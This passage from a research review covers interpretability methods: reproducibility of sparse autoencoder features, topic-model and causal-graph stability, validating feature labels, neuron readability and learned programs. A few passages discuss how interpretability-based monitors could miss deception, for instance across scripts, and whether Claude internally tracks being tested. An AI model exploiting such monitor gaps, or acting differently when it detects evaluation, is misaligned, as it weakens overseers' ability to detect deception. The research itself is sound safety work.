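Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This test is more lenient than the one for Pythia because it ignores the encoder.

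The average hides a split, since many features returned almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. Their comparison of designs on the same layer of GPT-2 included these results:

| Design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
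|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. Designs that reconstruct the activity better tend to learn less stable features, but JumpReLU reconstructed it nearly as well as TopK with about a third as many unstable features.

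Stable features contributed much more than unstable ones to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by deleting groups of features from the reconstruction. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly harmed GPT-2's predictions, while deleting the stable features did much more damage to both.

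The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface of the text. Among features with fairly accurate machine-written descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The figures for "phrase" were 4% and 32%. For example, one unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tor", and one stable feature fired on "no longer" and similar phrases. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 correctly predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable.

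Two autoencoders may find the same region of a model's activity without finding the same features. Suppose a language model represents something in a flat plane. One autoencoder covers the plane with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, which is a similarity of 0.5, so no feature recurs at the usual cut-off. But both sets cover the same subspace, which is all the points that weighted sums of the directions can reach.

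Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Repeated training recovered the ordinary features almost every time but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, although the learned subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict. Real unstable features behaved similarly, in that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did.

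The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than that from the simulation, because the shared region is large. The unstable features effectively filled 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of features, so much overlap is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

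### More data and larger dictionaries

More training data makes features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. As the data increased, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU. Reconstruction was already very close to the 500-million-token level at 25 million tokens, when most features still had no strict match.

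In one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the run at 5 million tokens responded to medical words, and the one from the run at 500 million responded to mathematical expressions and code. The runs seem to have used the same seed, because in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. Runs from different seeds might agree even less.

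More training data reduces the effect of the seed but does not remove it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of their main TopK dictionaries fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the number of features to 65,536, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2.

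To test whether dictionaries of different sizes share the same basic units, Leask and colleagues moved features between them. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding one of these to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Adding a feature that did have a close match tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. The change from improving to worsening came at a similarity of about 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, so a cut-off that suits one model may not suit another.

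Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The pressure for sparsity favours the nine combinations, although colour and shape are the more basic units.

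To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for the original features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features.

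### Topics that change between runs

Topic models had this problem long before sparse autoencoders. Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, ran LDA 100 times on each of ten collections of text, with 4 to 20 topics per model. They matched topics one to one between runs and compared each pair's ten most probable words, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. Two lists that share seven words score 7/13, or 0.54. The average scores for the ten collections ranged from 0.53 to 0.86.

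In five runs on *New York Times* articles, the word list for the sport topic always began with "game", but "football" made the top ten in only three runs and "yankees" in two. A reader would probably call the topic "sport" every time, so a name can be more stable than the variable it describes. Across 100 runs, every pair of runs also differed in the main topic assigned to at least one article.

Newer types of topic model aren't clearly more consistent between runs. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) compared a weather topic across ten runs of LDA and ten of the neural model D-VAE, and found that the D-VAE versions shared fewer words. However, the runs also differed in their settings. *TriTopic* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that standard models based on clustering often score only about 0.72 for agreement between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0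 means agreement no better than chance.

*The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) points out that two topic models may look different when judged by their topics and still organise the documents identically, much as features can change within a stable subspace. A researcher could use either model to find similar documents, but could not treat them as interchangeable when counting the topics in a newspaper.

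### How often an arrow returns

For Bayesian networks, researchers usually change the data rather than the random seed. The standard method comes from *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner, 2013; originally 1999). A program samples records with replacement from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size, so some records appear more than once and about 37% are left out. It learns a network from the new dataset, repeats this many times, and reports the share of networks that contain each arrow.

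Repeated training can produce very different results. In *Causal Discovery of Radiation Response Mechanisms in Human Cells* (2026), gene networks differed so much over ten resamples that the researchers kept only arrows found in at least half of them. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) compares four methods on brain scans, with 500 resamples each. For each pair of variables, it takes the share of graphs in which the first directly or indirectly causes the second and subtracts the share in which the reverse is true. The average size of this difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.73.

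The brain scans also show that a method can be consistent and wrong. The most stable method labeled one brain network a cause of another in 79% of resamples, while the second most stable method gave the opposite direction in 86%. At least one of these results must be wrong if the causes don't form a loop.

An arrow that returns in 80% of resamples doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being real. *Determining the Number of Non-Spurious Arcs in a Learned DAG Model* (2012) notes that these frequencies don't estimate how many arrows are genuine, and *Structure Variability in Bayesian Networks* (2009) says that the right frequency cut-off depends on the data. However, *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) cites a 2017 test of one algorithm in which the frequencies of directed arrows generally matched their chance of being right.

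### What recurrence is evidence for

A variable that doesn't recur can still have an accurate label. A map of a country's counties and a map of its river basins can both be correct, though few of their boundaries coincide. Paulo and Belrose, for example, found a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

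But it would be wrong to call that feature a unit that the language model itself uses, because another training run divided the same activity differently. This matters for safety because some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. If a third of a dictionary's features don't appear in eight others, the absence of a "deception" feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

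Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of dictionaries from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionary had fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activity almost as well.

Comparing features across seeds can also reveal a failure that isn't apparent from how well the features can be described. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Machine-written descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few of those features recurred between seeds.

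Finding the same variable in every run is weaker evidence that the variable is correct, because every run may make the same mistake. Belford and colleagues gave another type of topic model a carefully chosen starting point instead of a random one, and got identical topics in every run on eight of the ten collections. They warn that an arbitrary fixed starting point would also give repeatable topics, even if the topics were poor.

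In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested LDA on simulated documents with ten known topics. They generated 50 collections for each of five kinds of topic and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. Topics from different runs were generally more similar to each other than to the true topics. The main exception was when the true topics shared no words. In that case, LDA reliably found each topic's top ten words but still misjudged the probabilities across the whole vocabulary. One possible reason the runs resembled each other more than the truth is that they all used the same default settings, which could push the results in the same direction.

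A label can be wrong even when repeated training finds the same variable. A bird classifier that predicts "brown wing" from the bird's head will probably do so with any random seed. If a feature fires most strongly on the same passages in every run, a language model will tend to give it the same overly general description each time.

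## Whether a label predicts what the variable does

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that researchers who inspect features by hand typically get through about a hundred. Language models therefore write nearly all the labels and usually score them too, so a mistake made in both steps can go unnoticed.

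### Writing and scoring a label

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a language model label a feature from ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, rather than from its strongest examples. Researchers usually score a label by how often a second language model can use it to predict whether the feature activates on new passages.

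The test is easier than real use, so a label can score well and still be far too broad. When Korznikov and colleagues scored labels this way, half the passages activated the feature. Suppose a label scores 0.90 on such a test, with a 10% error rate both on passages that activate the feature and on those that don't, and the feature fires on 600 of 100,000 ordinary passages. Someone using the label to predict where the feature fires would find 540 of the 600 but also wrongly pick 9,940 of the other 99,400, so only about 5% of their picks would be right.

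A label can also score well when it captures only something correlated with what the feature responds to. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace this warning to the OpenAI researchers who first automated the labelling of neurons, in 2023. If a feature fires on legal language, and every legal text in the sample is about immigration, the label "immigration" will score well until someone tests it on legal texts about other subjects, such as contracts.

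A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may fire on unrelated passages or follow a clear pattern that the language model missed. For example, a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" responds to spelling mistakes, but a language model looking for a shared topic would miss that. Kim and colleagues try to separate these cases by comparing three independently written labels on three different scores. Agreement is some evidence that a label is right, though they acknowledge that the labels may share the same biases. A sensible label isn't even evidence that the network has learned anything, as the untrained GPT-2 showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with other methods, including probing and causal analyses.

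### When a feature fires

Chanin and colleagues identified feature absorption and studied it using the first letters of words. A feature labelled "begins with S" may fire on almost every word that starts with S but not on "short", because "short" has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the language model's activity for "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the word itself, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with dictionary entries of length 1 could use two entries, whose strengths would add up to 2, or a single entry that points halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the single entry has the lower penalty. It also loses no information, because "short" always begins with S. Training therefore favours a "short" entry that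 includes the initial letter, and the general entry for that letter stops activating on "short".

Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary doesn't solve this, according to Bal's (2026) summary of that work in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The usual score is also unlikely to reveal the problem, since a small sample of passages rarely includes the missed cases. Kim and colleagues describe a related failure in which two features divide a concept such as mathematics along no meaningful line. Each feature looks clean by itself, so researchers have to compare pairs of features to find this failure.

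Features can also disappear when a phrase becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so we would expect the features for "shovel" to fire on both phrases. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 chains of phrases. Each chain begins with a noun in a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel", and adds up to five adjectives one at a time. They recorded which features fired on the noun itself and calculated the share of the original features that went silent:

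$$R=\frac{\text{features that fire on the bare noun but not after the adjectives}}{\text{features that fire on the bare noun}}$$

If 20 features fire on "shovel" and 14 of them still fire on that word in "yellow shovel", the share that stops firing is 6/20, or 0.3. Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much adjectives change the concept for a person and how much they change the set of active features. In simulated data, by contrast, a large enough dictionary mostly kept the old features and added new ones.

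This result makes it risky to read the active features as a list of the properties of whatever the phrase describes, but it doesn't prove that any particular label is wrong. A language model may process "shovel" differently after "yellow", and some features of the bare noun may have represented its position in the sentence. TopK autoencoders can't pass the test, because any newly active feature has to replace another.

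Changing the alphabet is a stricter test, because it leaves both the words and their meaning the same. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets, and added a reworded version and an unrelated sentence for each. Native speakers checked and corrected the rewordings. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features were active on the last token.

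Many of the features did seem to respond to meaning. Overlap between two texts was measured as the number of features they share divided by the number active in either. It averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each text has 15 active features, that means about 8 shared features instead of 3 or 4. Changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence gave an overlap of 0.73, and rewording an English sentence gave 0.63.

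The labels were less reliable. Karne chose features that fired on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose Neuronpedia labels described the text's content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian translation up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also missed up to 1.35 times as many sentences in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The gap between languages grew in the later layers.

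Karne notes that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that worked in English and Russian. The test also counts a feature as missing if it fires earlier in the sentence but not on the last token, but this rule applies to every language and is unlikely to explain the difference between the two alphabets. Karne's explanation is that the labels describe how features behave on the languages and scripts most common in the model's training data. If a "deception" feature had the same problem, a monitor based on it would miss more deception in Serbian than in English, and no one could tell this from the feature's label.

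### What a feature causes

A feature can fire exactly where its label implies and still have a different effect on the model than the label suggests. Researchers test a feature's effect by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity as it generates text, or by ablation, which sets the feature's strength to zero.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The label came from the passages that activated the feature most strongly. Pushing the feature far enough in either direction made the model say less often that it was only an AI, although the label implies that boosting the feature should have the opposite effect. Without steering, the model gave this disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity,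 and at the strongest boost it gave none. At half that boost, it wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

The rate was already 87.5%, so boosting the feature could hardly have raised it much further. The strongest boost was nearly two thirds as large as the model's typical activity, so it may have damaged the model. Another feature seemed to show the same rise and fall, but only because the text broke down. The evidence from a second model, Gemma-2-2B, is cleaner. Moderately suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent by every measure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened Qwen's 50 top-ranked features and found no others that switched the style and kept the text coherent, because steering damaged the text before it changed the style. The experiment therefore gives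 little idea of how common such switches are.

Labels for single features may also fail to predict what those features do together. Three of the Qwen features had the labels "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three kept the sentences grammatical but replaced their content with placeholders. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers changed the activity by the same amount in random directions.

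An autoencoder's dictionary entry can point in almost exactly the same direction as a true feature and still never fire when that feature is present. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network dropped 10 of them and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained autoencoders on the network's activity and looked for the dictionary entry closest in direction to each of the 22. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching entries never fired when the true feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of the 22 never did. Some of the entries that never fired had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the true feature.

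The failures in the good autoencoder occur because a network that is short of space can put two features that rarely occur together at opposite ends of the same line. The usual matching score ignores the sign, so a single dictionary entry matches both features equally well. But an entry's strength can't be negative, so the entry fires for only one of the features and can't be used to detect the other. Steering still works for both, because an experimenter can subtract the entry as well as add it.

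Bal also audited a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. Only seven had a close match in the dictionary, and one of those seven entries was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert entries among close matches could be anywhere from below 1% to 58%. More worryingly, a handful of entries were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

Researchers often look for features that accompany a behaviour and then try to change the behaviour through them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that the feature most strongly associated with a behaviour may not be the one that affects it most. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first by association barely changed this probability. Ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised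 it to 0.403, although it altered the model's activity only a quarter as much as ablating the first. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

The underlying difficulty is that ordinary text doesn't include the changes an experimenter makes. Suppose a model's output depends on two quantities, *x* and *y*, and *y* is zero in every recorded case. The formulas *x* and *x* + 10*y* fit those records equally well, and more records in which *y* is zero won't help to choose between them. But if steering raises *y* by 1, the first formula predicts no change in the output and the second an increase of 10.

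Anyone who has the model's weights can avoid this problem by calculating the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each part of the activity changes. If *H* is the activity, Δ(*H*) is the planned change and *F* is the output, the predicted effect on one prompt is

$$\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of language model and autoencoder. Where ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases. A linear fit between the feature's activity and the output was correct in only 17–35%. This is worse than chance, probably because the fit uses only the last token and so predicts no change for features that fire earlier.

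### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with English text. The method uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns the model's activity at one point into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in activity.

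Šekrst and Geld argue that a false description can pass this test because it can still give the second copy enough information to work out which state the first copy started from. In the same way, people at a party can find "the man drinking a martini" even if his glass contains water.

One of Šekrst and Geld's examples is whether Claude can tell that it is being tested. Some descriptions attributed to Claude a belief that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model and made the prompts more realistic, the measure based on these descriptions changed as expected. Some internal state therefore tracks the difference between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would have changed in the same way, so the experiments don't show that the state is a belief about being tested.

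A false or doubtful description can still help researchers find a real problem. In one case, descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian. The researchers investigated and found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

A test is more convincing when researchers use the label to predict a specific result in advance. When other Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". After they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the answer would probably have been different. Šekrst and Geld accept this as the best available standard, but note that it takes a lot of human effort for every prompt. That makes it hard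 to apply to a dictionary with millions of features.

### Choosing features and retesting labels

Some of the failures come from picking the wrong features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Arad and colleagues, who found that features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that produce it in the output. Someone who chooses a steering feature by what activates it may therefore conclude that autoencoders are bad for steering, when another feature in the same dictionary would have worked.

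Better selection helps. Guo and colleagues used gradients to choose sets of features, and ablating these sets on new prompts had larger average effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation and similar measures. Labels sometimes predict effects well. The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked highest for Qwen had a label about the philosophy of mind, and boosting it put philosophical vocabulary into recipes and explanations of car engines. Suppressing the top feature in each of their three models cut that model's characteristic vocabulary to between 9% and 40% of its usual rate. But a large effect isn't enough to confirm a label, because the gradient measures how much a feature matters to a chosen output, and somebody still has to check whether the effect matches the label.

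Labels need to predict less when researchers use features to analyse a collection of texts, because the features only have to help sort the texts, whatever they cause inside the language model. Jiang and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of 61,521 labelled features fired on each one, and looked for features that fired more often in one collection than in another. For texts with known differences, they rated from 0 to 1 how closely the top five features matched those differences. The average rating was 0.75 for film descriptions from different genres and 0.8 for answers in different tones.

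They also compared different chatbots' answers to the same questions. Some existing labels were bad, so they relabelled the 200 features that differed most. A language model turned the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and another judged every answer against each hypothesis. This procedure found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. Finding such differences with language models alone used 2 to 8 times as many tokens.

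A wrong label does little harm here, because the final check tests the hypothesis against the answers themselves, without using the feature. A hypothesis based on a wrong label usually fails that check. A language model still does the checking, but judging whether an answer clarifies an ambiguity is a much more familiar task than describing a direction in another model's activity.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, adds a statistical safeguard for economists who work with open-ended survey answers. In one example, half the participants in an experiment receive some information, and everyone then writes their reaction. A program records which of about 10,000 features fire on each reaction and tests every feature for a difference between the two groups. At the usual 5% error rate, about 500 features would appear to differ even if the information had no effect.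 Carlson's method instead limits the probability of more than a chosen number of false discoveries.

A language model then labels the features that passed. It reads examples from the survey itself, because ready-made labels usually describe new kinds of text poorly, and a further test scores each label on held-out answers. The first test can show that a feature differs between the groups even if its label is wrong. The label's score indicates whether it's safe to report that difference as, say, "more mentions of politics". When Carlson applied the method to data from three published studies, it reproduced existing findings and added new ones.

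### Ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are readable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

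A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

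Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata considers this a sensible extension of the same job. But someone who labelled the neuron "the letters iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself", so a neuron with a clear history can still be hard to describe in a phrase.

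*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron labels more directly, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. A language model given the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test has the same weakness as the usual score for features, because random text contains few near misses.

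Their other two tests are harder to pass. In one, a language model used the description to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the neuron's actual activity with the simulation recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored. In the other, a language model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results mostly concern strong activity, where the descriptions work best. Weak activity seems to matter less, since silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

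Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated topics have a single effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron's machine-written label describes what activates it and doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap read what neurons contribute using the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

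This may explain part of the disagreement with *NeuronScope* (2026), which holds that many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns and that a single description of such a neuron tends to be vague. The "John" neuron supports both views because its inputs are unrelated but its output is easy to name. A label that covered only its inputs would be vague or incomplete.

If most neurons are readable, researchers have less need for a learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, so tracing how a model reaches an answer using neurons needn't involve more parts than using features. Neurons are also part of the model, so they are fixed once it is trained, while a dictionary varies with its random seed and leaves some of the model's activity unexplained.

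Learned combinations of neurons can still be useful. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), features built from groups of neurons that are active together steered three families of language models better than sparse autoencoders did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons that steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. A dictionary also lets researchers choose how finely to divide the model's activity, and they can train one on the activity that passes between layers, where there are no neurons to label. These are good reasons to use a dictionary for some tasks, but weaker than the original claim that neurons are unreadable.

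For neurons, the number of labels to read may be a bigger problem than their accuracy. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would mean reading far more labels, even if every label were correct.

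## Learned programs and the languages they are written in

A label for a neuron or feature is a guess about something nobody designed, whereas a person may have defined every kind of part in a learned program. Research on such programs consists mostly of case studies. These show that a learned program can be readable, but few measure whether people read it correctly.

### Characters made of pen strokes

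*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that finds a short probabilistic program for drawing an unfamiliar written character from one example. A stroke begins when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts, and it consists of smaller movements separated by brief pauses. Each stroke after the first can start at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of earlier strokes. Each run of the program varies the movements randomly, so the drawings differ slightly.

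The system learned a stock of small movements from 30 alphabets. For a new character, it searches for the programs most likely to have produced the image. The search determines the number of strokes, their shapes and how they connect, but it can't introduce a part that isn't a stroke, a movement or a connection.

This restriction didn't make the system less accurate. Given one example of a character, it had to find the same character among 20 different ones from the same alphabet. It made errors 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best neural network tested. When Lake and colleagues allowed only one curve per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

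The researchers also asked people to tell the system's drawings from human ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 52% of the time with finished drawings, 59% with films of the characters being drawn, and 71% with films made after the researchers had randomised the system's information about the order and direction of strokes. This is some evidence that the learned strokes resemble the ones people make. But the judges only saw drawings, and never had to read a program or predict what it would draw.

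### Reading a pattern off a program's text

*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar approach to time series, such as monthly airline passenger counts. The system builds programs from five basic parts: a constant, random noise, a smooth curve, a linear trend and a periodic pattern. A grammar lets it add or multiply two programs, or join them at a change point, where the series switches from one pattern to another.

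Each part is a formula for how strongly the values at two dates tend to vary together. For a pattern that repeats every 12 months, a standard formula is

$$k(d)=\exp\left(-2\sin^2\frac{\pi d}{12}\right)$$

where *d* is the number of months between the dates. This gives 1 for dates a year apart, 0.37 for dates three months apart and 0.14 for dates six months apart. "Periodic" is the right name for this part whatever the data are, because the name describes the formula.

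The system starts with a random program and repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen piece of it. It keeps or rejects each change by a rule that depends on how well the new program fits the data. In the long run, this produces each program in proportion to its probability given the data. The probability that a series is periodic is then simply the share of sampled programs that contain a periodic part. Suppose that a made-up series gives five programs:

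| Program | Linear | Periodic | Change point |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear + periodic | yes | yes | no |
| linear × periodic | yes | yes | no |
| smooth + periodic | no | yes | no |
| linear + smooth | yes | no | no |
| linear + periodic, then linear only | yes | yes | yes |

Four of the five contain a periodic part and one contains a change point, so the estimates are 80% and 20%. For real airline data from 1948 to 1960, Saad and colleagues sampled 60 programs. Of these, 95% contained a linear trend, 95% a periodic pattern and 22% a change point. All 60 contained noise because the system adds it to every program it generates.

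The percentages also depend on the grammar. It chooses a basic part with probability 0.70 (0.14 for each of the five), adds or multiplies two smaller programs with probability 0.27, and creates a change point with probability 0.03. Let *q* be the chance that a random program has no change point. Such a program is either a single basic part or a sum or product of two programs without change points, so

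$$q = 0.70 + 0.27\,q^2$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.94. About 6% of programs therefore contain a change point before the system has seen any data, and the same reasoning gives 29% for a periodic part. The airline data raised these figures to 22% and 95%.

Saad and colleagues tested the method on five real time series and a flat line. They counted a pattern as present if it appeared in more than half of the programs, and this gave the right answer every time. They also designed a second language for data tables, which puts related columns in the same block. On 16 selected pairs of columns, this approach was right about 14, compared with 8 for ordinary correlation. It missed two real relationships, which appeared in 66% and 77% of the programs, because the cut-off for this test was 80%. With the 50% cut-off used for the time series, it would have been right about all 16.

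These are good results for reading structure directly from a learned model, and the reading is simple enough to automate. But the meaning comes from the parts that people designed. The grammar has no exact part for a rise in sales every Easter, which falls on a different date each year, so the search would have to approximate it with other parts. The names of those parts would still describe the formulas correctly but could mislead a reader about the sales. Finding a part in the text also doesn't show how much it matters. A part with a period of a century would still count as periodic, even though it would look like a slow bend in 12 years of data.

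The method is also hard to scale, because the time for each step grows with the cube of the number of observations. Prediction quality settled after about 10 seconds for series of 150 to 180 observations, but was still improving at the time limit for a series of 1,000.

### Routines that a system invents

A fixed set of parts limits what a system can learn, so some systems add their own. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) learns to solve problems by writing programs. In each cycle, it first searches for programs that solve a set of training problems, with a neural network suggesting which parts to try. Then it looks for fragments that many solutions share and turns them into new routines that later programs can use. Finally, it trains the network on the problems it has solved and on new ones it has made up.

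When learning to process lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 routines. It first learned to filter a list, then used that routine to find the largest number, and used that to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The resulting program needs five function calls, compared with 32 when written with the original functions.

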